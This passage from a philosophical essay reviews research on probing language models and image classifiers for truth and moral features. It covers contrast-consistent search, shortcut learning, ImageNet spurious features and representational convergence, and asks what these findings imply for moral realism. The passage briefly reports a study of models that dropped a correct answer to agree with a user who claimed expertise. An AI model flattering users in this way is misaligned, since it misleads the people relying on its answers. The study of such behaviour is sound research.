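Garg applied this to a 2023 study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a truth direction. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, wording alone scored between 0.97 and 0.99, since a number that begins with "ninety", for instance, is usually the larger one. A high probe score on those statements is therefore weak evidence of a truth direction. But a wording classifier trained on them scored only 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97. Wording can't explain why the probes closed 94% of the gap between that classifier's score and a perfect one.

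Probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social class did worse in the same comparison. They scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but predictions from the conversation's wording alone scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations were role-plays meant to reveal these attributes, and Garg concludes that the scores can't be used to tell whether the model represents its users at all.

A probe can also score above its floor and still detect something that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's activity and see how the output changes. They either add a direction to the activity while the model is running, which is called steering, or remove one, which is called ablation.

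### A search for truth without labels

Truth is a good concept to start with because people can check the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a method intended to work even where people can't supply the answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

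It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and completes it twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No". After subtracting the average activity for each kind of ending, it trains a probe that gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Nobody tells the probe which version is right. Training only has to make this quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \bigl[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\bigr]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

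The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten collections of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. (The loss doesn't reveal which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading was more accurate.)

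The probe also stayed accurate when prompts were misleading. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, which lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to have found something closer to truth than the model's output.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by following any rule that sorts questions into two groups, whether or not the rule has anything to do with truth. For example, the rule could be to answer "yes" if the question has an even number of words. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so the probe answers "no", with p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. These add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. The same calculation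 works for every other question.

The proof does not show whether training ever finds such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In the first, the task was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using the activity of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

Contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods all did well without the extra words, but adding them cut accuracy on the reviews to 50%, the same as guessing. The simpler methods, which look for large differences in the model's activity, now separated reviews with "banana" from reviews with "shed". Contrast-consistent search did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

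Stray words like "banana" are unlikely in a real dataset, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from someone called Alice about whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

In a third experiment, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent search runs gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. The simpler methods were mostly unaffected.

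The second experiment gives evidence that the probes didn't detect what they were meant to, but it doesn't show what they detected instead, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to know. It could have been Alice's opinion, or only whether the prompt used the same word, "positive" or "negative", in both places.

A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activity still contained the information about the reviews. The unsupervised methods had picked up something more prominent.

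### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Training on labels doesn't guarantee that a probe learns truth either. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at every layer of four models on statements like the one about Paris. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. The shifted test used similar statements containing "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". On these, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

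A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way, because "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair but is false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well, so the model does compute something closer to truth by that point. Anyone who tested only an early layer, using only statements without "not", would have wrongly reported a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes became less reliable when checking a statement took several steps, as with long sums.

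Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements without changing their meaning by adding typos, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also trained new probes on the altered statements, so low scores can't be explained by probes having been trained only on the original wording.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but it fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. The same pattern appeared in all four model families, and even on questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was far behind the best systems of late 2026, although the larger Llama models in the study were no more robust than the smaller ones.

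The broadest of these studies, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), covers five kinds of statement: true by definition, true by observation, true by logic, true in a story, and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind was nearly perfect on that kind and did well on the other four.

The same probes failed on flattery. Ying and colleagues tested them on cases in which a model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and the AUC was about 0.55. A probe trained on every kind of data, including these cases, worked on all of them. So a general truth direction exists, but a probe trained only on facts doesn't find it.

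It is less clear whether the model uses that general direction. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most of the narrower directions made it slightly better. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of several narrower ones that the model actually uses. If so, the general direction is accurate and widely useful to researchers but has no role of its own in the model.

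*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a much simplified model to give a possible reason why training on text produces a truth feature. If the text so far has been true, the model can rely more heavily on its stored facts to predict the next word, so a feature that tracks truth improves prediction. The same reasoning applies to a text that keeps to the facts of Middle-earth.

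### Features for things that do not exist

People write a lot about things that don't exist, and what they write follows patterns. Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street and plays the violin, so a feature for Holmes would help a model predict a detective story. Horoscopes describe Leos as proud and Virgos as fussy, so a feature for star signs would help a model predict the next line of a horoscope, whether or not the stars influence anyone.

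Holmes and the star signs are illustrations, but Farquhar and colleagues expect models to contain features like these. They argue that representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups and cultures would help a model predict internet text.

The Ying study provides some direct evidence. Its fictional statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which the researchers labelled true. Probes separated such statements from false ones about the same stories almost perfectly, and probes trained on facts about the real world also did well on the fictional statements. Since the stories are fictional, the activity these probes detect can't simply be a record of real events.

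*About the Unreal* (2025) makes the corresponding point about language, that "Superman is strong" is correct only relative to a body of stories. Researchers who study truth probes therefore have to decide how to label such sentences. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts fictional statements in a separate class, neither true nor false, whereas Ying and colleagues had labeled them "true" or "false". Either choice can produce an accurate probe, so accuracy can't show which is right.

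Fiction also affects a model more generally. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two BERT models, each trained on 2 billion words, to find out what novels contribute. The models guessed hidden words almost equally well (65% and 63%), but the gap varied by type of word, and the study concludes that the language of character organises a model trained on fiction.

Models can usually tell real things from fictional ones when asked. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) pairs each fictional thing with a real one of the same type, such as an invented mineral with an actual one, and measures how much more probability a model gives to the word "real" for the real thing than for the fictional one. For invented things this gap was 0.938, close to the maximum of 1. The models had learned this distinction from text, and training on more text could weaken it. When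 the researchers trained 25 models on one false fact each, the average gap fell to 0.620, although the models' confidence in real things stayed at about 0.95.

Like the network that predicted Father Christmas's visits, a probe for star signs could be accurate even though the stars have no influence on character. It could predict someone's sign from a horoscope's description of their character by relying on how astrologers usually describe each sign.

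### A moral direction in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a moral direction in BERT. They chose verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", put them into questions like "Should I lie?", and recorded BERT's activity for each one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which this activity varied most, which accounted for about 26% of the variation. They could score any other phrase by its position along this direction, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

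They compared the scores with human opinion by putting similar yes-or-no questions to 29 students and 234 people online. BERT's scores correlated with the share of people answering yes at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Alarming verbs alone can't explain the correlation, because "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4.

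The direction also identified the acceptable sentence in 84% of 966 sentence pairs from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. Guessing would give 50%. One pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person.

The success depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues had picked verbs that earlier work had identified as strongly positive, strongly negative or neutral. When they used random verbs, the main direction correlated moderately with people's answers at best, and sometimes not at all. Human judgement had therefore shaped the data before the analysis began, even though nobody labelled the model's activity.

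The direction may also partly track how pleasant or friendly a phrase sounds. People rated "greeting my friend" and "helping old people" almost equally, between 0.8 and 0.9, but BERT scored the greeting 0.8 and the help 0.1. When the researchers had BERT fill in an adjective for helping old people, its most likely word was "dangerous". Two phrases aren't enough to establish what the direction tracks, but a feature for the tone of the surrounding words would produce errors like this.

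Schramowski and colleagues claim only that such models mirror the norms of the people who wrote the training text. They take no position on what is actually right or wrong.

### Moral verdicts and the wording of a question

ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, also lets researchers train a network on moral labels directly. One part contains everyday scenarios that crowd workers wrote and labelled as clearly wrong or not. RoBERTa classified about 90% of these scenarios correctly on the ordinary test, and about 63% on a harder test from which the researchers had removed examples that were easy for networks.

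The filter was meant to remove superficial cues, so the drop suggests that RoBERTa had been using some, but it doesn't show how much RoBERTa relied on them. Choosing examples that networks tend to get wrong will lower a network's score even if it takes no shortcuts, and wrongly labelled examples are also more likely to remain after filtering. A cleaner shifted test would break one known link at a time, as the "not" statements did for truth.

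In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues had trained on 1.7 million human moral judgements. People who checked its verdicts accepted about 92% of them, but members of the public soon found that they could change a verdict by adding a few words. For example, Delphi approved of committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy". The mention of happiness seems to have outweighed the mention of genocide. People probably approve of most actions that are described as having pleasant outcomes, so this cue would have predicted their judgements well in training.

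In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared newer chatbots' answers to moral dilemmas with those of people in the United States. The chatbots favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, a tendency people did not show.

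The second bias can make a chatbot contradict itself. It might answer no when someone asks whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, and no again when the same person asks whether to keep quiet about it. A stable verdict on the friend's case can't have produced both answers. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from that training.

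The wording test is useful here because it doesn't require agreement about ethics. We can see that the two answers conflict without knowing whether reporting the friend is right. But passing the test would not be enough to show that the learned concept is real, because a system can also be perfectly consistent about star signs.

### Tests that change the activity

A chatbot's errors don't show what features it contains. Several 2026 studies used Moral Foundations Theory to look inside models. According to this psychological theory, moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

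In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models. They found a direction for care by subtracting the average activity for other scenarios from the average for scenarios about care. They did the same for the other moral concerns, with breaches of mere convention as a control. They then checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled, and found that the models separated the concerns in ways that matched human judgement.

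Steering along these directions also shifted the models' moral outputs in predictable ways. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have a structured set of moral concepts and do more than imitate moral phrases. It is good evidence that the models use these features. But a feature for the way people talk about suffering would also change what a model writes about care, so steering alone does not show what the features represent.

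Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for six moral concerns and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.26 for the moral probes and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral ones, so the moral probes have something in common. The common element might be a general sense of moral relevance, or it might be emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study doesn't rule out emotional charge.

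These probes only had to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. Results are much weaker on the harder task of recovering how people classify a particular case. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to predict a ten-part profile of human moral categories from models' activity. The best model's activity accounted for 26% of the variation, and for 34% in care and harm, the easiest category to recover. Vices were generally easier to recover than virtues.

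The most informative shifted test so far comes from Cho, Li and Leshinskaya's *Value Entanglement* (2026). They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad actions, each in four versions with more and more grammatical mistakes. About 40 people rated each sentence for morality, and about 40 others rated it for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77, although the sentence has no grammatical mistakes. A sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages scored 9.29. The researchers checked whether the model was just reacting to unusual sentences, but that did not explain the effect.

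Cho and colleagues also put watches and clocks of different prices into the background of the same 17 actions and asked models how valuable the objects were. Qwen2.5-7B tended to rate the objects as less valuable when the action was less moral. Its answers had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the action and at most 0.30 with the actual price.

Cho and colleagues then found a moral direction in the model's activity and reversed each sentence's position along it. The correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones fell from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers, so the direction does contribute to moral ratings. Its price ratings improved, with the correlation with real prices rising from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings improved as well. Ratings of the size of animals, which have nothing to do with value, did not change. (Removing the direction without reversing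 it gave unreliable results.)

The direction therefore also affects judgements of other kinds of goodness. Cho and colleagues suspect that this comes from the many uses of the word "good" in the training text. But the direction is probably more than a general sense of good and bad, because the influence ran mainly from morality to the other judgements. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's moral ratings and only about 0.05 with grammar. The largest commercial models did not mix up morality and grammar, though morality still affected the price estimates of smaller ones such as GPT-5.4 nano.

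### Whose judgements the labels record

These studies differ in their methods, but all of them measure success against human moral opinion or something derived from it.

| Study or system | What it used as the standard |
|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers from 29 students and 234 people online |
| ETHICS | Crowd workers' labels for short scenarios |
| Delphi | 1.7 million human judgements, and people's acceptance of its verdicts |
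| Yu and colleagues | Scenarios sorted by moral concern, and Reddit posts that people had labelled |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Sentences that a language model wrote from human examples |
| Cho and colleagues | Average ratings from about 40 people for each sentence |

A network that does well by these standards has at least modelled the judgements of some group of people, which is more than the classifiers that learned only annotators' writing habits achieved. Whether its success is also evidence for moral facts depends on what explains those judgements.

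The label "true" differs from a moral label because someone can check on a map whether Paris is in France. When Schramowski and colleagues asked about eating meat, the students' average answer was 0.0, halfway between yes and no, and the online group's was 0.8. BERT's score was −0.6, so it failed to predict either group's answer. But someone would have to settle whether eating meat is wrong before they could say that BERT's moral judgment was mistaken.

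## What rate of failure the cases support

In nearly every case so far, a network predicted well by using a feature that responded to something other than the target property. Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the predictive features that turned out to be sound. Only the ImageNet counts include both kinds for a large set of features.

| Cue | Target property | Kind of failure | How researchers found it | Features counted |
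|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and other textures | being a cat, a bottle and so on | partial tracking at most | images with conflicting cues; removing one cue at a time | none |
| Feeders, water, mountains | being a hummingbird, a drake, an ibex | mistracking | people inspected features one by one | 5,000 neuron-class pairs; 10,000 components |
| "Nobody", "sleeping" | contradiction between sentences | mistracking | a classifier that never saw the premise | none |
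| Words that two sentences share | entailment | mistracking | sentences where overlap gives the wrong answer | ten patterns, all chosen as suspicious |
| Hospital tokens, shoulder position | pneumonia, COVID-19 | mistracking | scans from other hospitals; edited scans | none |
| The clinic, probably | drinking beer | mistracking, probably | a network could identify the clinic from the X-ray | none |
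| Smiles, source of the photograph | a criminal kind of face | mistracking, and probably a missing target | portraits from a third collection | none |
| Patterns people cannot see | being a cat, a dog and so on | unknown | training on photographs that look mislabelled | none |
| Whether a city and a country match | truth | mistracking | statements containing "not" | none |
| General goodness, perhaps | being wrong | unknown | sentences that varied morality and grammar separately | none |

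Several other cases produced percentages, but not of features. ResNet-50's 78% for texture is a share of its answers, and the hypothesis-only classifier's 67% is a share of sentence pairs. The closest thing to a count of features in text is UNMASK's nine out of ten patterns, but all ten were already suspect.

The list of cases is also biased, because a network that diagnoses pneumonia from a metal token makes a better paper than one that diagnoses it from the lungs. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 networks and find that 50 take a serious shortcut. If they publish all 50 of those cases and only ten of the sound ones, 50 of the 60 published cases, or 83%, will involve shortcuts, when the true rate is 5%. Magnus and Callender describe the opposite selection bias, in which a realist samples only theories that are already well established.

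### Which quantity the counts estimate

Singla and colleagues inspected only neurons that were already important for a class, so their 12.6% is an estimate of the failure rate (f), not of the base rate of on-target features among all candidates (b) or the chance that an off-target feature predicts well (q).

The same failure rate can occur with very different values of the other two quantities. Suppose 1,000 features pass the selection, 874 on target and 126 off target, and every on-target candidate passes. The other two values then depend on how many off-target candidates there were before selection.

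| On-target candidates | Off-target candidates | Base rate (b) | False-success rate (q) | Failure rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 874 | 12,600 | 6.5% | 1% | 12.6% |
| 874 | 1,260 | 41% | 10% | 12.6% |
| 874 | 252 | 78% | 50% | 12.6% |

In the first row, off-target features hardly ever predict well, as the no-miracles argument requires. In the last row, half of them do, so the argument's second premise is false. So neither side can use the 12.6% to settle whether it would be a miracle for a feature to predict well without tracking the target.

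The network has 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes, which make about 2 million possible pairs. Workers judged one in every 410 of them, and nobody knows how they would judge the rest. Each class also contributed exactly five neurons, whether the network relied mainly on two neurons for that class or on twenty.

### What moves the figure

The failure rate depends most on the criterion for failure. The criterion probably explains most of the gap between the 3.2% that Neuhaus and colleagues found and the earlier 12.6%. Under Gardner and colleagues' rule, the rate for single-word features would be 100%. The ImageNet figures would also rise if a core feature had to distinguish the labelled object from similar things, because the mountain feature can't do this for "volcano".

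Counting by class gives higher figures than counting by feature, because a single spurious feature is enough to count a class as affected. The 12.6% becomes 35.7% of classes, and the 3.2% becomes 23.3%. If Singla and colleagues' spurious features had fallen on classes at random, about 49% of classes would have had at least one, and very probably none of the 1,000 would have had five, but 15 did. The failures are concentrated in certain labels, several of which name things that photographs seldom show alone, such as space bars and seat belts. In the 357 affected classes, 35% of the inspected features were spurious, and in the other 643 none were, so an average over all the labels is a poor guide to any one of them.

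The rate also depends on the unit counted. The 5,000 pairs draw on at most 2,048 neurons, which means many neurons appear in several pairs. A rate per neuron would require a rule for classifying cases like the mountain neuron, which is core for three classes and spurious for three. Components avoid some of this repetition, but they are combinations the researchers constructed, and the network has no separate part for each one.

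The workers' mistakes can make the figure too high or too low. Most features are core, so mislabeling even a small share of them produces many false "spurious" verdicts. If the workers' majority vote was wrong about 5% of the core features and 5% of the spurious ones, about 229 of the 630 spurious verdicts would be mistakes, and the true rate would be 8.4%. If the workers instead mislabeled no core features but missed a third of the spurious ones, the true rate would be 18.9%. Singla and colleagues' second check does not rule out either possibility, because a neuron can respond consistently to a feature that the workers misclassified.

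Any count that relies on people looking at pictures would miss some shortcuts. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces of how a photograph was taken and processed, such as its JPEG compression settings. In ImageNet, these settings are only very weakly associated with the labels, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether networks exploit such links, the researchers recompressed the training photographs with 22 combinations of settings and linked each category to one combination, more strongly in some versions than in others. The stronger the link, the more the compression interfered with a ResNet-50's object recognition. With a strong link, the network's accuracy fell on ordinary photographs but rose on test photographs that had the same link, so the shortcut would have raised its score on a standard test.

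Compression affects the whole picture, so a heat map for a feature that detects compression traces could easily cover the animal, and workers would then vote "core". The robust networks in the ImageNet counts may also be insensitive to most of these traces, as they are to many of the invisible pixel patterns.

Newer training methods can reduce some failures while increasing others. Training on ImageNet-21k made networks less likely to mistake a bird feeder for a hummingbird, but Stojnić and colleagues found that it also made them more sensitive to compression, which is more closely linked to the labels in that collection. They found similar links in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images, where photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. When they strengthened the links between camera settings and topics, the networks they trained became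 more sensitive to a change of camera. Blurring the training images, altering their colours and turning some of them grey greatly reduced this sensitivity in a ResNet-50. The failure rate therefore depends on developers' choices, and a figure for networks from 2021 and 2022 may not hold for later ones. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that scaling up has not solved the problem and that large language models also exploit shortcuts specific to their datasets.

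### Whether agreement between networks filters out false features

If off-target features are accidents of a single network, comparing networks should expose them. Suppose half of all candidate features are on target, and in any one network 90% of the on-target candidates and 10% of the off-target ones predict well. The failure rate, meaning the share of predictive features that are off target, is then 10%. Keeping only the features that also predict well in a second network lowers the rate to 1.2% if the two networks acquire features independently. But if an off-target feature that predicts well in one network has a 90% chance of doing so in the other, because both learned from the same photographs, the rate stays at 10%.

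*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim about agreement, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For each input, its main measure finds the few other inputs (ten, for example) that each of two networks represents most similarly, and calculates what share of these the two networks have in common. Among 78 image models, the ones that did well on more tasks agreed with one another more. The paper also compared how language models represented Wikipedia captions with how image models represented the matching pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image models.

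Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The third reason counts against the idea of a filter, because a shortcut is often simpler than the rule people wanted. Huh and colleagues also allow that a system built for one special purpose might do well with shortcuts, or even with representations "detached from reality".

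The agreement is also far from complete. The highest score between a language model and an image model was about 0.16 out of 1, which would mean the two shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Some measures give two unrelated networks a score well above zero, and the score rises as the networks get wider, that is, as they use more numbers to represent each input. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Both effects make larger networks look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

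To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the score many times. They took as their threshold τ a score that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s (with a maximum of 1) so that anything up to the threshold counts as zero:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

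For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. The correction was applied to 204 pairings of a language model with an image model. For linear CKA, a common measure that compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85, partly because chance agreement is only about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

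Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks improve, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation. The 2026 paper *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it is still unclear how to interpret the contrast.

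Even if two networks agreed perfectly about which images are neighbours, both could still be relying on a shortcut. If both treat feeders as a sign of hummingbirds, both will place an image of a feeder with no birds close to an image of a hummingbird.

### Why networks share shortcuts

Networks trained on the same data meet the same misleading cues, which is why bird feeders fooled networks of quite different designs.

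Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks with controlled amounts of overlap in their training data and tasks. In one experiment, both networks saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but the labels ranged from shape for one network and digit for the other to shape, digit and colour for both. The networks' representations became more alike as their tasks overlapped more, and in other experiments as they shared more training examples. Combining the two had the strongest effect. Agreement between networks can therefore come from shared training data and tasks, whether or not the labels are any good.

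The training procedure is another shared cause of failure. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on, so neither input is informative by itself. It proves that when the data also contains a simple cue that correlates with the answer, a simple network no longer learns this rule from a number of examples that would normally be enough. Any network with the same preference for simple cues will tend to learn the same shortcut.

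Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after controlling for whether the same company had made them. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

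The tests themselves explain some of this agreement. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer. But a similar pattern appears in forecasting, where no one writes an answer key in advance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from three leading companies on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Asking a second model is therefore much less informative than asking a second person.

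In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that 14 language models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (similarity 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If agreement came from getting reality right, the models should be more alike on the problems they can solve. Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a calculation right. The similarity figures are uncorrected CKA scores, and Usama and Chang also found that untrained networks scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), which is a reason to distrust the absolute values. The difference between hard and easy problems is more believable, because it comes from comparing the same models and also appears with a nearest-neighbour measure.

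### What agreement leaves undetermined

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a philosophical objection that better measurement would not remove. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active when they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what makes this state represent "dog", so that responding to the horse is a mistake, rather than "dog or horse in poor light", so that it isn't. The state's pattern of activity fits both interpretations, so it can't determine which is correct. This is known as the disjunction problem.

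Measures of agreement compare patterns of activity, so they have the same problem. If two networks each have a feature that rises for hummingbirds and for feeders, both features might represent hummingbirds and sometimes err, or both might represent "hummingbird or feeder" without error. The networks' agreement is equally good evidence for either interpretation. Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends on its function, including what later parts of the system use it for. That could make a feature's content more definite, but only if the later use distinguishes the bird from the feeder, and the two often appear together in ordinary training photographs.

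Different networks can also learn a similar structure around something that does not exist. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks trained on different languages and kinds of data share a great deal of structure, but deny that this shows the networks have found the fundamental structure of reality. Their example is "dragon", which sits near "serpent" and "monster" in a network trained on English and near "serpente" and "monstro" in one trained on Portuguese. Pictures of dragons similarly sit near pictures of serpents and monsters. Ramidi and Scharp argue this without measuring it, but it is very plausible, since English and Portuguese writers tell similar stories.

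Checking whether networks agree can still detect some failures. It can expose a quirk of one network, such as the altered images that fool only the network they were designed for. If the networks were trained on data from different sources, it can also expose a quirk of one dataset, because a model trained only on text has no access to JPEG settings or hospital tokens. It is much less likely to expose a shortcut based on a correlation that also holds outside the dataset. Waterbirds do spend time on water, and a model could learn that link from books as easily as from photographs.

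### The range, and what lies outside it

For the most important features of the robust ImageNet classifiers, a defensible failure rate is between about 3% and 13%. The lower figure counts features that can produce the label without the object, and the upper one counts features that respond mainly to something outside the object. By class, between 23% and 36% of labels have at least one such feature among those inspected, and the known omissions make the true share higher. The two ends of the 3% to 13% range use different definitions of failure, so the range is not a margin of error, and annotator mistakes could put the true rate under either definition outside it. For ordinary image classifiers, language models and moral features, the evidence shows that failures happen but doesn't support a particular rate.

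All of the counts were also made on the assumption that the target property was real. Singla and colleagues' workers saw the name and definition of an object, links to Wikipedia and three photographs, and then decided whether the highlighted feature was part of that object. This procedure requires an agreed idea of the object, but the object doesn't have to exist, so a category's failure rate is not evidence of whether its object is real. If ImageNet had a category for paintings of dragons, workers could judge wings and scales to be core features, and the category might have a failure rate of zero. All five of the features inspected for "space bar" were spurious, although space bars exist.

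## What the rate implies for moral realism

Moral realists and anti-realists could both use the ImageNet counts. A realist might point out that workers judged about 87% of the important image features to be core, and conclude that a feature that predicts moral judgements probably tracks a moral property. An anti-realist might answer that the feature probably doesn't track one, because networks constantly take shortcuts.

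Both arguments apply a rate from one population to another without showing that the two are alike. The 87% comes from the most important neurons in an image classifier. The moral features come from language models, and researchers found them by deliberately searching, often with labels or carefully chosen verbs. Most of the anti-realist's cases became known because something had gone wrong. Magnus and Callender criticised both sides of the debate over scientific realism for similar reasons.

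It is also unclear what would make a moral feature "core". ImageNet's workers could check whether a heat map covered the bird. Suppose a moral feature responds to the victim's suffering in descriptions of theft. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, would call this feature core, because they think theft is wrong due to the suffering it causes. Someone who thinks theft is wrong because it violates the owner's rights would call the feature spurious, since they think a theft that nobody notices is still wrong. The workers would have to settle this ethical dispute before they could count core and spurious features.

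Even a rate from the right population would assume that the target exists. For a feature that predicts moral judgements,

$$P(\text{tracks wrongness}) = P(\text{wrongness exists}) \times P(\text{tracks wrongness} \mid \text{wrongness exists})$$

The ImageNet counts could only help estimate the last term, the chance that the feature tracks wrongness if wrongness exists, because the things they cover, such as hummingbirds and space bars, do exist. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that wrongness exists and uses the realist's 87% for that term, the chance that the feature tracks wrongness is 26%. If the term were 10% instead, the chance would be 3%. In both cases, the chance that wrongness exists is still 30%.

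### Approval as a rival explanation

People wrote the labels and the training text, and what they wrote depends partly on what they approve of. A feature that rises with disapproval would therefore help a network predict moral judgements, whether or not the disapproval is a response to moral facts. A feature might also track sentiment (how pleasant or upsetting a description is) or norms (which rules people enforce).

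Researchers can separate moral wrongness from some of its correlates, such as negative sentiment and norm violation. Funerals are upsetting, but hardly anyone disapproves of them, so a feature that groups them with thefts is probably tracking sentiment. Parking on a yellow line breaks a rule, but many drivers do it without guilt, so a feature that groups it with cruelty is probably tracking norms.

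Separating disapproval from wrongness is much harder. A shifted test would need acts that people condemn but that are not wrong, or wrong acts that people accept. To choose them, the researchers would need a way to tell which acts are wrong without asking people.

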